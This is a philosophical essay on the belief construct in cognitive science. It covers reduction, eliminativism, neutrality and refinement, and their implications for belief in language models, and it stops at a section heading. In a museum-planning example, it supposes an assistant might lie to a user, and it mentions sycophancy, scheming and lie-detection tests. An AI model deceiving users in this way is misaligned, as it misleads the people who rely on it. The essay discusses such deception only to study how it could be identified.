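# Belief in cognitive science: reduction, replacement, neutrality or refinement, and what each implies for machine belief

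## What belief is and what cognitive science might do with it

Belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. Philosophers and psychologists use the word more widely than ordinary English speakers, who tend to say "I believe" to express either faith or doubt. In the wider sense, a person believes that 2 + 2 = 4, that a mug is on the desk and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, mostly without thinking about these things. People ordinarily explain what someone does by citing beliefs like these together with desires. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was some in it.

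Scientists explain behaviour in much the same way, though often in other terms. Social psychologists have preferred "attitudes" or "cognitions", and cognitive psychologists write of "expectations" or "credences". Researchers who study placebos use the word "belief". They may give some smokers cigarettes with nicotine and others cigarettes without it, then tell half of each group that their cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they do not. This separates the effect of the drug from the effect of the belief. Gu and colleagues reported in 2015 that the belief that one is getting nicotine affects cravings, and a form of learning from reward, more than the nicotine itself does.

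Researchers disagree about whether results of this kind earn belief a lasting place in science. Porot and Mandelbaum open *The Science of Belief* by asking whether belief is merely a state in our everyday view of the mind or also has a place in cognitive science. The dispute is about the belief construct, meaning belief as a theoretical posit in a science of the mind, rather than the everyday word. In *Belief and Cognitive Science*, Moore (2021) argues that scientists work with a concept that philosophers abstracted from messy ordinary usage. On his account, oddities in how English speakers use the verb "believe" don't count against the construct.

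### Attitude and content

Belief is the standard example of a propositional attitude, a state such as believing, wanting or supposing that is directed at something that can be true or false. The state's content is what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the person, A is the attitude and P is a sentence expressing the content. For example, Ahmed may hope that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else doubts or fears it. Sentences in different languages can express the same content, as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do.

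Attitude and content vary independently. For example, people can have different attitudes to the content that the museum is closed on Mondays. A tourist believes it and goes on Tuesday. A guard who works every Monday wants it to be true. A manager supposes it in order to work out what a shorter week would save. If the museum in fact opens on Mondays, the tourist is mistaken, but the guard has only failed to get a day off. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is meant to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it.

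In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that understanding an AI system requires knowing both the content it represents and its attitude toward that content, such as whether it is a belief or a goal. If we know only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if we know the whole content, we may not know the attitude, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal.

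A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certain that the content is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as shut has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. On the usual account, they should be willing to pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. It is unsettled whether credence and plain belief are one kind of state or two.

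### What makes a state a belief

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists explain belief through some form of functionalism, the view that what a mental state does makes it the kind of state it is. A hard drive can be steel or plastic, magnetic or optical, and it counts as a hard drive because of how it stores and returns data when a computer prompts it. Similarly, a state counts as a belief because of its functional role, meaning what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states.

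Evidence typically produces belief, as when the tourist reads the notice on the museum door saying that it is closed on Mondays. A belief then combines with desires to produce actions that would satisfy those desires if the belief were true, so the tourist who wants to see the paintings comes back on Tuesday. Beliefs also interact with other mental states. If the tourist also believes that today is Monday, she will conclude that the museum is closed today and take the closure as given when she plans the rest of the week. All of these patterns are only typical. A tourist who hates paintings has the same belief and does nothing about it, which is why nobody has managed to define a belief by listing the behaviour that goes with it.

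According to Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2023), philosophers have reached no consensus on what belief is, and for any property that might define it, some apparent beliefs lack that property. Delusions, for example, can be sincerely asserted without producing much of the conduct expected of a belief. A patient with Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced a close relative, yet may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing person. Some philosophers conclude that the delusion is not a belief, others that it is one, and others that it falls in between.

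Beliefs can also be occurrent or standing. The tourist's belief about Mondays is occurrent while she is thinking about it in front of the notice, and standing for the rest of the week, including while she sleeps. On a common picture of memory, a standing belief is a stored representation that becomes occurrent when something calls it to mind. But not every belief can be stored separately, because anyone who knows that there are eight planets also believes, in some sense, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Philosophers usually call a belief tacit or implicit if the person can derive it quickly from something stored.

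### Folk psychology

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states. Some philosophers use the phrase more narrowly, for a theory in the brain that makes the practice possible, or for the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people would accept. Children take some years to master the practice. In an experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Joseph Perner, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes, a puppet named Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to the refrigerator. When asked where Maxi will look for it, children up to about four typically answer "the refrigerator", where the chocolate is, while children over five typically answer "the cupboard", where Maxi thinks it is. On the usual interpretation, the younger children do not yet understand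 that a belief can be false.

Many philosophers hold that people manage all this by using a theory. We cannot see beliefs directly, so we infer them from what people have seen, said and done, and then use them to predict what people will do. These predictions appear to rest on generalisations. Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher who did most to defend belief as a scientific notion, gave an example. If someone wants a certain outcome, believes it will not happen unless some condition holds, and believes they can bring that condition about, then, other things being equal, they will try to bring it about. Suppose a man wants rain and believes that it will not rain unless he washes his car. We can correctly predict that he will try to wash it, even though his belief is absurd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that such generalisations resemble scientific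 laws because they also let us infer what the man would have done if he had believed something else. They have exceptions, but so do the laws of every science except basic physics.

One weakness in the case for a theory is that philosophers have written down only a handful of such laws. Defenders reply that people can use laws they can't state, just as speakers follow the grammar of their language without being able to recite it. Rival accounts rely less on a theory, or not at all. Simulation theorists think that we predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place and seeing what we would decide. Daniel Hutto suspects that we often rely on plain regularities, so that we expect a driver to stop at a red light because drivers generally do, without thinking about what this driver believes.

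It matters whether folk psychology is a theory, because theories can be false. Early chemists explained combustion by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning released. When chemists rejected that theory, they concluded that phlogiston did not exist. If beliefs are posits of a theory in the same way, evidence could in principle show that they don't exist either.

### Four stances

Cognitive scientists and philosophers have proposed four main things to do with the belief construct.

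- Reduction: to believe something is to stand in a certain computational relation to an inner sentence that has that content. In Fodor's version the sentence belongs to a language of thought, a hypothesised inner system of representation with sentence-like parts and a grammar. Science keeps belief and explains what it consists in.
- Replacement, also called eliminativism: belief belongs to a false theory and should give way to other posits. Paul Churchland, whose paper of 1981 is the best-known statement of the stance, expected a completed neuroscience to supply them.
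- Neutrality: scientists can explain what inner states represent without deciding whether those states are beliefs. The philosopher Fred Dretske, for one, regarded the question of how rich an animal's representations must be before they amount to beliefs as a boundary dispute about terminology.
- Refinement: belief should stay in science, and scientists should sharpen it, divide it or grade it as the evidence requires. Moore defends a version that he calls modest integrationism. He accepts that research may one day break belief up into successor states, and denies that it has done so yet.

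### The question about science and the question about machines

Whether science should use the concept of belief is a separate question from whether a given machine has beliefs, though people often confuse the two. Someone may be convinced that human psychology needs the concept and still find that a particular chatbot has no beliefs. Conversely, superficialists hold that facts about belief depend on behaviour, and perhaps experience, and not on inner architecture. They can credit a machine with beliefs because of how it behaves, while doubting that a science of inner mechanisms has any use for the concept. Moore also discusses eliminativists who are milder than Churchland. They would stop using belief in science because they consider it too coarse, but would leave everyday talk of beliefs alone.

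*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers whether language agents, systems in which a language model acts with the help of memories and plans written in ordinary language, can have beliefs and desires. It reviews the leading accounts of both and concludes that a wide range of them, including Fodor's, imply that such agents can. The paper's argument doesn't bear on whether psychologists should keep using the construct of belief.

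One account in the paper's survey, psychofunctionalism, does tie the two questions together. It holds that belief is whatever plays the causal role that scientific psychology discovers. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* starts from this account and concludes that whether beliefs are real is an empirical question. For a psychofunctionalist, psychologists must find the role before anyone can check a machine against it. Since they will have found it in humans, a machine that works very differently inside might fail the check however sensibly it talks, and *AI Wellbeing* allows for that result.

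### Language models, probes and interventions

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, that developers train to predict text. The connection strengths are called weights. During training, a program adjusts them on an enormous body of writing until the network gives high probability to the words that come next. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. When a user types a question, the network turns it into numbers and passes them through the connections, producing temporary patterns called activations. From these the network computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further, on examples of good answers and ratings of its own attempts, so that it will answer questions and act as an assistant.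 Separate conversations with the same model use the same weights, but their text differs and so their activations do too. Chalmers applies the older distinction to this design, so that a network would encode standing attitudes in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations.

Researchers have two basic tools for finding out what the activations represent. The first is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a feature from the activations. To look for a representation of cats, a researcher feeds the network pictures with and without cats, records the activations in some part of it, and trains the probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, information about cats is present in that part of the network. However, such correlations are easy to find, and the network may not use the information. Researchers therefore also use interventions, in which they change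 activations or weights and observe how the network's behaviour changes. If strengthening a pattern makes a model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats. Probes thus provide evidence about what causes a state, and interventions about the state's effects, which are the two things that most philosophical theories of content appeal to.

### The museum case

Suppose Marta asks an assistant built on a language model to plan four days in a city. The assistant writes that the museum is closed on Mondays, puts the visit on Tuesday and fills Monday with a walk along the river. When Marta suggests meeting a friend in the museum's café on Monday, it warns her that the café will be shut too. In another conversation, Joel asks the same assistant which days the museum is open, and it includes Monday in its list. Neither user has told the assistant anything about the museum's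 hours.

In Marta's conversation, the assistant's output fits much of the role of a belief. It asserts the content, builds a plan on it and draws a further conclusion from it. The inconsistency in Joel's conversation counts against this but doesn't rule it out, because people are inconsistent in similar ways. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes fragmented models of memory, in which a person may store beliefs in separate compartments, and correcting a belief in one may leave related beliefs in another unchanged. Since such an inconsistency wouldn't show that a person has no beliefs, it can't by itself show that a machine has none.

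It is also unclear what would hold the belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, distinguish a model, meaning one set of weights, from an instance, meaning those weights together with the text of one conversation. They had two models each reason several times about the same case, such as whether a player in a game was secretly the werewolf, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the answers to a single case depended on the preceding stretch of reasoning. Something belief-like therefore differed between instances of one model in those experiments, so Marta's assistant and Joel's might be two believers who disagree.

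People who hold the four stances will investigate the case differently. A reductionist will look for an inner sentence about the museum that plays the right role in the planning. An eliminativist will look for a better explanation of both conversations that doesn't mention beliefs. Someone neutral will try to establish only what the network's states represent about Mondays. A refiner may ask whether a middling credence, or a belief confined to one conversation, fits the facts better than an unqualified belief.

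The answer matters in practice because people define lying and deception by what the speaker believes. Smolin and Wilder argue that deception requires knowingly misleading someone, and they extend the point to sycophancy and scheming. Tests for lying in AI systems also assume that the system has beliefs to compare with its statements. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise says that the concepts of deception and intention depend on belief, but notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that attributing beliefs to artificial agents is controversial. Suppose the assistant tells Joel that the museum will be open on Monday, and he arrives to find the doors locked. If the assistant believed when it answered that the museum would be closed, it may have lied, and its developers should find out what in its training encouraged that. If it had no such belief,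 it made an error that checking the museum's website would have prevented.

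## Reduction: belief as a relation to an inner sentence

Fodor set out his account of belief as a computational relation to an inner sentence in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and defended it again in *Psychosemantics* (1987). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of someone who believes that whales are mammals. The inner language, often called Mentalese, has words for whales and mammals, which can combine into a sentence meaning that whales are mammals. The person believes this because they bear the right psychological relation to that sentence.

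Philosophers usually describe the relation metaphorically, by saying that the sentence is in the person's "belief box". They mean that the person's mind uses the sentence, or is ready to use it, in the ways characteristic of belief. On Fodor's account, the tourist, the guard and the manager in the earlier example all have an inner sentence meaning that the museum is closed on Mondays. The sentence gives their attitudes the same content, but the attitudes differ because each person's mind uses it differently. The tourist has it in a belief box, the guard has it in a desire box, and the manager's mind treats it as a supposition.

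Fodor thought that this language is innate and the same in all humans. Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, illustrates the idea with a Korean who shares Aristotle's belief that dry food is good for people. On Fodor's view, the two have the same inner sentence, although Aristotle would have expressed it in Greek. Gilbert Harman proposed instead that people think in sentences of their own natural language. His version needs no extra language, but it is unclear how it accounts for the beliefs we readily ascribe to infants and dogs.

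### What it means to have a sentence in the head

To make sense of the idea, Stich imagines a tiny screen inside the head, covered with English sentences. If they were the text of Gibbon's Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire, they would have nothing to do with what the person believes. They might instead match the person's beliefs, so that "there is an elephant in front of me" appears when an elephant arrives and vanishes when it leaves. But even matching sentences would be only a by-product if a surgeon could remove the screen without changing anything the person thinks or does. They would be the objects of belief only if the person's inferences and actions depended on them. Stich suggests testing this by covering one sentence and seeing whether the conclusion that should follow from it fails to appear.

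A brain could store sentences in a neural code, even though it has no screen and nothing in it looks like writing. An audiobook cassette also stores sentences that nobody can make out without the right machine. The neural code would have to pair words with types of neural state, and pair grammatical relations, such as being the next word, with relations among those states.

### How syntax can respect meaning

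Brain processes are physical, so they respond to physical properties, and it is hard to see how they could respond to what a sentence means. Fodor took his solution from logic and computing. He treated mental processes as causal processes that operate on the syntax of representations, which is the symbols they contain and how those symbols are arranged (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*).

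Stich's example is an inference device that reads two sentences about Italians and adds a third. It could work as follows, with inner symbols written in capitals.

1. The device searches the belief box for a sentence that begins with ALL. It finds ALL (ITALIAN, PASTA-LOVER), which means that all Italians love pasta.
2. It copies the symbol ITALIAN and searches for a sentence that begins with IS and has that same symbol in second place. It finds IS (SVEN, ITALIAN).
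3. It starts a new sentence with IS. It takes SVEN from the sentence about Sven and PASTA-LOVER from the sentence about Italians.
4. It puts the result, IS (SVEN, PASTA-LOVER), in the belief box.

The device compares only the shapes of these symbols, regardless of what they refer to, so it would do the same with ALL (GLORP, FEP) and IS (ZIM, GLORP). Whenever the two starting sentences are true, the new one is true as well. Logicians choose rules so that this holds whatever the symbols other than ALL and IS mean. A machine that follows such rules will therefore reason correctly about Italians without any access to Italians or to the meaning of "Italian".

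The rule need not be a sentence in the belief box. *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) describes such rules as built into the mind's architecture, so that people follow them without representing them. If the rule were only another sentence, it would need a further rule to apply it, and so on without end.

The same method extends to action. Suppose Sven wants to visit New Zealand and believes he must get a visa to do so. A device can match the sentence in his desire box with the sentence in his belief box about what the visit requires, and add a new desire, to get a visa.

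But the form of an inner sentence does not determine its meaning. Stich imagines that IT'S RAINING appears on the inner screen of a German speaker, Otto, whenever it snows. Otto also has an inner sentence meaning that flowers need plenty of snow in spring, and when IT'S RAINING appears he says "Es schneit". He clearly believes that it is snowing, despite the shape of the symbols. Fodor therefore needed a separate theory of content to explain what gives inner sentences their meaning, while Stich went on to propose a psychology that uses only their syntax.

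### What "reduction" means here

Fodor wrote in 1975 that his account "reduced" propositional attitudes to attitudes toward formulae in an inner code. He identified belief with a computational relation and argued against identifying each belief with a type of brain state.

Fodor's best-known argument uses Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People pay one another with coins, notes, cheques and, in some societies, strings of shells. No physical description fits all of these payments and nothing else, so nobody could restate the law in the terms of physics, but economists can still use it. He thought that psychology is in the same position. Two people who believe that whales are mammals might have physically different brain states, just as two computers can run the same program on different circuits.

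In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor distinguished the laws of psychology, which mention what people believe and want, from the lower-level computational mechanisms that make those laws hold. Someone who accepts this distinction can explain belief without replacing the vocabulary of belief. For a similar reason, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* places him between two older views he disagreed with: dualism, the view that the mind is a non-physical substance, and behaviourism, the attempt to analyse talk of the mind as talk of behaviour.

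### Productivity

People can believe indefinitely many things, including things nobody has considered before, such as that elephants despise bowling. Fodor called this the productivity of thought. It is easy to explain if thoughts consist of reusable parts. With a thousand names and a hundred verbs, a mind could form 100 million sentences of the form "A loves B" or "A despises B" while storing only 1,100 symbols.

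The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the alternative, in which an organism might enter one state when P is true and another, with no part in common, when P and Q are both true. An organism built this way throughout would need a new state for each new thought.

The argument depends on an idealisation, since people have finite brains and lives and think only a limited number of thoughts. Defenders attribute those limits to memory and time, as linguists do when they say that English has infinitely many sentences. A critic can reject the idealisation and say that the range of human thought is very large but finite. Even then, it is hard to see how unstructured states could account for such a large range.

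### Systematicity

The argument from systematicity does not require the idealisation. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can normally also think that Mary loves John. We should expect this if both thoughts contain the same three symbols in a different arrangement, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were a separate, unstructured state. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later turned the argument into a dilemma for theorists who model the mind as a neural network.

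*Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* sets out the argument in steps. Our understanding of language is systematic because sentences have parts. Since language serves to express thought, understanding a sentence means grasping the thought it expresses. Thought must therefore also be systematic and have parts. The argument is convincing for people who speak a language, but it does little to show that the thoughts of animals and infants have parts. For example, we can't assume that a dog able to think that the cat is chasing the squirrel could also think that the squirrel is chasing the cat.

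Representations can also be built from parts without being sentences. A map-like system that can show the river north of the mountain can also show the mountain north of the river, and its symbols can be combined into any number of maps. Productivity and systematicity are therefore good evidence that thoughts are built from parts, but weaker evidence that they are built like sentences. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept this and count both features as evidence for a language of thought, not as part of its definition. They rest most of their case on other findings.

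### The success of belief-desire explanation

In Psychosemantics, Fodor describes a stranger who phones from Arizona to invite him to lecture the following week. Fodor agrees and names his flight. From those few words, the stranger can predict that Fodor will come through a particular airport at three in the afternoon, which no physicist could do. The stranger makes this prediction by assuming that Fodor wants to give the lecture and believes that this flight will get him there.

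Fodor inferred that the generalisations behind such predictions are roughly true. If they are, people have states with content, and those states cause behaviour. The generalisations also often depend on logical form. People who believe that all As are Bs and that all Bs are Cs tend to conclude that all As are Cs, whatever A, B and C are. Inner sentences have logical forms, and the device described above shows how such forms could have effects.

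The last step is weak because successful prediction supports the claim that people have beliefs much more than the claim that beliefs are relations to sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. His neighbours could predict him by his beliefs as well as they predict anyone, without knowing what is inside his head. Fodor's answer was that something must explain why the predictions come true, and that computation over inner sentences was the only serious proposal. This was more persuasive in 1975 than it is now. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that the language of thought is not the only serious proposal and never really was.

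Inner sentences explain one logical oddity of belief. In Stich's example, David may believe that Bart is a spy without believing that the president of Yale is a spy, even though Bart is the president of Yale. If believing involves having a particular sentence in the head, this is no more surprising than finding one sentence on a blackboard and not the other. But as Stich points out, the explanation is simple only if David's inner sentences are in English. If they are in a universal inner code, Fodor also has to explain how an English sentence picks out the right inner sentence.

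### Six marks of a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that the case for a language of thought has grown stronger since 1975. They describe such a language by six properties, and regard many of these, perhaps all, as typical but not strictly necessary.

- Discrete constituents: separate parts stand for an object and for each of its features. We can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest, whereas in a picture of a pink square the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
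- Role-filler independence: JOHN is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.
- Predicate-argument structure: the system applies a predicate to a thing and produces something true or false, as in "John smokes".
- Logical operators: there are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- Inferential promiscuity: representations are available for inference automatically, without help from a natural language.
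- Abstract content: a symbol can stand for bottles in general without specifying a shape or colour.

These properties don't logically have to occur together. A system might have abstract symbols but no way of combining them. If psychologists keep finding several of the properties together in one kind of representation, a language of thought would explain why. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for such clusters where sentence-like representations seem least likely, including in vision and in the minds of animals and infants.

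Some evidence comes from studies of object files, the temporary records that the visual system keeps of objects as they move. In a standard experiment, people see two shapes on a screen, each with a picture or word inside it. The contents vanish, the shapes move, and an item appears in one of them. People identify the item faster if they saw it earlier in that shape. Gordon and Irwin found that this advantage persists when the preview is a picture of an apple and the later item is the word "apple". The advantage doesn't carry over from "bread" to "butter", so association alone can't explain it. The record seems to contain something like APPLE, without the details of a particular apple. In other experiments, people remember a feature correctly but assign it to the wrong object, which suggests that the mind stores objects and features as separate parts.

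Mody and Carey tested logical inference in young children. In an older task, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups, A or B, and shows that A is empty. Children as young as two choose B, and so do many animals. They might be reasoning "it is in A or B, it is not in A, so it is in B". But they might only think that it may be in A and that it may be in B, and drop the first possibility when they see that A is empty.

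Mody and Carey therefore used four cups and two rewards. They hid one reward in A or B and the other in C or D, then showed that A was empty. A child with only a list of possibilities has three equally good choices left and should pick B a third of the time, but a child who uses "or" and "not" knows B has a reward. Two-and-a-half-year-olds failed, three-year-olds succeeded, and five-year-olds did best. Pepperberg and colleagues later gave a version of the task to Griffin, an African grey parrot, who chose the certain cup on nearly every trial and did better than the five-year-olds.

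Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggest that the youngest children fail because the task strains their memory or because they have trouble with negation. They cite work on twelve-month-olds who saw one of two objects placed in a cup without being able to tell which. When the other object came into view, the infants' pupils dilated and their eyes moved to the cup, as adults' eyes do when they make the inference. Leahy and Carey prefer a simpler explanation, in which children and animals imagine one possibility at a time. Chimpanzees provide some evidence against that. When food was in one of two opaque boxes, they pulled the ropes of both, but when the boxes were transparent, they usually pulled only one. However, when a reward falls through a forked tube, chimpanzees and children under four put a hand under only one exit. The parrot's performance is hard to explain without something like "or"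 and "not", but the evidence from infants still fits both explanations.

An experiment by Kurdi and Dunham comes closer to belief itself. It tested implicit attitudes, the quick evaluations that many psychologists had thought were mere associations. Participants read that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and that if they saw a purple pentagon, they could conclude that he was malicious. If implicit attitudes were only associations, participants should have stayed neutral towards Ibbonif, since his name had appeared with one good word and one bad one. But those who then saw a purple pentagon showed a negative attitude to him on a test of automatic responses. In another version, some participants wrongly reasoned backwards from the conclusion of a conditional, and their automatic attitudes changed to match the mistake.

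### Objections to the modern case

The journal published Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' article with some thirty commentaries. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators all lead to predictions that fit human thinking poorly. In his view, the hypothesis describes how people ought to think. *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023) treats sentence-like models as useful simplifications of processes that don't fully meet the hypothesis's requirements. Hartshorne and co-authors are more sympathetic. They agree that the mind contains language-like representations but say that we can't understand these apart from the rest of the mind's machinery.

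Showing that a result fits a sentence-like model does not show that no rival fits it as well. Piantadosi and colleagues compared models directly. They taught people invented concepts, such as a "wudsy", which might be the tallest object that is either blue or green, and then checked which models learned as people did. Models that used only similarity to past examples did poorly. Those with a full set of logical connectives did better, and those that also had words like "all" and "some" did best. In their reply to the commentaries, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) list many questions that experiments have yet to answer.

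Even if they interpret every experiment correctly, the results support less than Fodor claimed. An object file is a perceptual record, not a belief, so finding sentence-like structure in it doesn't show that believing is a relation to a sentence. They also allow that one mind could have several languages of thought, perhaps with different rules. The studies of implicit attitudes are more relevant to belief, because they show automatic states changing in response to evidence and logical form, as beliefs do.

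### Beliefs that nobody has stored

Tacit beliefs, such as the endless series of beliefs about the number of planets, are a problem for Fodor because nobody could store a sentence for each one. The usual reply is that people can quickly derive them from stored sentences. This makes the boundary of belief vague, because quickness is a matter of degree. A theorem that a mathematician can derive in ten seconds might count as a belief, but one that takes a week would not. This vagueness does little harm, since everyday talk of belief is vague too.

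A harder case comes from Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who explained belief through patterns of behaviour. A chess computer nearly always brings its queen out early because of the many specific strategies it follows, but no instruction in its program states or implies that it should. Someone watching it play might still say that it thinks it should get its queen out early. If a person's behaviour could come about in the same way, that person would have a belief that is neither stored as a sentence nor derivable from stored sentences.

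Fodor answered that a computational theory requires a system to represent the things its rules operate on, such as the positions of the chess pieces, but not the rules themselves. So he could deny that the computer has a belief about its queen and still say that it represents where the queen is. He required an inner sentence only when a belief takes part in a mental process, for example when it leads to a decision.

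This answer is consistent, but it has a drawback: most of the beliefs we ordinarily attribute to people will not be relations to any actual sentence, and Fodor's identification will hold only for beliefs that play a causal role. He can't avoid this by counting every belief-like pattern of behaviour as a belief, because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view would then risk collapsing into the rival view that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways.

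### Maps and images

Some representations that guide action may be more like maps than sentences. If you move a mountain north on a map, its position relative to the river, the coast and the oasis changes at once. If you change "15 km" to "20 km" in the sentence "the mountain is 15 km north of the river", no other sentence changes until someone works out the consequences. People often seem to adjust many beliefs together without effort, which supports the map view.

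Sentences do better than maps on other points. "There are some lakes east of the mountain" leaves open how many lakes there are and what shape they are, and it is difficult to draw a map that does the same. Inconsistency is also easier to explain with sentences, because a person can store two conflicting sentences and never compare them. A single map puts the mountain in one place, so someone who thought in maps would need several to hold inconsistent beliefs, and some way of relating them.

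Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that maps lack some of the six marks. Moving a tree's marker on a map changes the position it represents the tree as having, so the symbol is not independent of its role. But they accept that some thought uses image-like representations rather than sentence-like ones, partly because of experiments on mental rotation, in which people take longer to match two drawings of an object when they must rotate one of them further in imagination.

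This concession creates a problem for reduction in its original form. Suppose a hiker finds her way to an oasis with a mental map, which she also uses for planning and inference as people use their beliefs. It would be odd to deny that she believes the oasis is south of the mountain merely because her representation is a map and not a sentence. A reductionist could say that belief is a computational relation to some suitable kind of inner representation, of which sentences are one example. That version is easier to defend and keeps most of what Fodor wanted, but it gives up the claim that every belief involves a sentence.

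### What a machine would need

Fodor's account does not restrict belief to brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning that water is H2O. When someone asks which elements water contains, the robot finds the sentence, combines it with others and answers. If it also used the sentence in planning and further inference, its being made of silicon would give a reductionist no reason to deny that it believes water is H2O.

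Storing a sentence isn't sufficient for belief. A database of opening hours may record that the museum is closed on Mondays, but if it only returns that record on request, it doesn't use it as a believer would. Producing sentences isn't sufficient either, because the account concerns what causes them.

In the museum case, a reductionist would ask why the assistant told Marta that the museum is closed on Mondays, scheduled her visit for Tuesday and warned her about the café. If one inner sentence caused all three, the assistant believed it. That sentence would need separable parts for the museum, for Mondays and for being closed, and the same parts would have to appear in other thoughts, such as the thought that the museum is open on Tuesdays. Researchers could apply a version of Stich's test by suppressing the suspected state in the network and checking whether the plan and the warning changed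 together.

A language model takes its own earlier text as input when it produces each new word, so the assistant's English sentence about Mondays could have caused the later warning. Someone who accepts, as Harman does, that thought can be in a natural language might count that sentence as the object of a belief. But the sentence can't explain why the assistant wrote it, so the reductionist must still find a suitable state in the network's activations or weights.

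Joel's conversation doesn't settle the question, since a mind can store a sentence and fail to retrieve it. If the assistant's weights encode the right sentence but the assistant didn't retrieve it when Joel asked, it had a standing belief that played no part in its answer to him. If the network contains no such sentence and produced both answers from loose associations among words, on Fodor's view it had no belief about the museum's hours, even when it planned Marta's trip correctly.

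## Replacement: belief as part of a failing theory

A reductionist who found no inner sentence about the museum in Marta's assistant would conclude that the machine lacks something people have, but an eliminativist doubts that people have it either. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, predicted that a completed neuroscience would displace folk psychology instead of explaining what its terms refer to. People might eventually use the new theory even to describe their own thoughts. He presented this as a possibility to take very seriously and said that the facts did not yet support a stronger claim.

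If eliminativism is true, the consequences are large. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, give the example of historians who ask why Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. He may have wanted to abolish slavery, or thought that signing would weaken the Confederacy. Eliminativism would make both explanations false, because Lincoln would have had no wants or thoughts. Therapists who try to rid their patients of irrational beliefs would also be trying to remove something that doesn't exist.

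### Churchland's argument

Churchland's first premise is that folk psychology is an empirical theory, with laws that ordinary people rely on. One law is that anyone who fears that P wants P not to be true. Another is that anyone who believes that P, and that if P then Q, will believe that Q unless they are confused or distracted. He compared these with the laws of physics. "Has a mass of" must be completed by a number, and "believes that" by a proposition. The laws of physics use arithmetical relations between numbers, and the laws of folk psychology use logical relations between propositions.

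Fluent, confident reports of one's own beliefs are compatible with there being no beliefs. This is the usual answer to the objection that we know our own beliefs directly, without any theory, and Stich and Ravenscroft trace it to a fictional story that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told in 1956. In the story, our ancestors can talk only about public objects and behaviour until a genius called Jones proposes that people's speech results from hidden inner episodes resembling speech. He teaches others to explain one another's behaviour this way, and they later learn to report their own episodes without first observing their own behaviour. They would then talk about their thoughts much as we do, and just as confidently, but Jones's theory might be wrong, in which case all of their reports would be false.

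Next, Churchland argued that folk psychology leaves most of the mind unexplained. It explains almost nothing about why people sleep, what mental illness is, why some people are more intelligent than others, or how someone catches a ball on the run. It doesn't explain how the brain constructs a three-dimensional scene from two flat images, or how memory finds the right item so quickly. He thought learning was the most serious case. Folk psychology treats learning as acquiring and manipulating beliefs, but infants have to learn how to store and manipulate beliefs, and that learning can't depend on the skill they don't yet have. Fodor could reply that the language of thought is innate, so infants have the basic skill from birth.

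The third premise concerns the history of folk psychology. People once used it to explain the weather and the sea, and thought the wind could be angry and the moon jealous. Over the last two or three thousand years they have stopped applying it literally to anything but humans and the higher animals. Churchland thought that even there it has hardly improved, and that we are barely better than Sophocles at explaining what people do.

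Finally, he argued that folk psychology does not fit with the sciences around it. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly form one connected account of how human beings came to exist and how their bodies work. Beliefs and desires have no place in that account, and Churchland saw no sign that they would gain one. He considered this a worse failing than the unexplained phenomena or the lack of progress, because scientists may reasonably be patient with a troubled theory if it fits well with neighbouring theories. He compared folk psychology to alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape.

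### Lakatos's test

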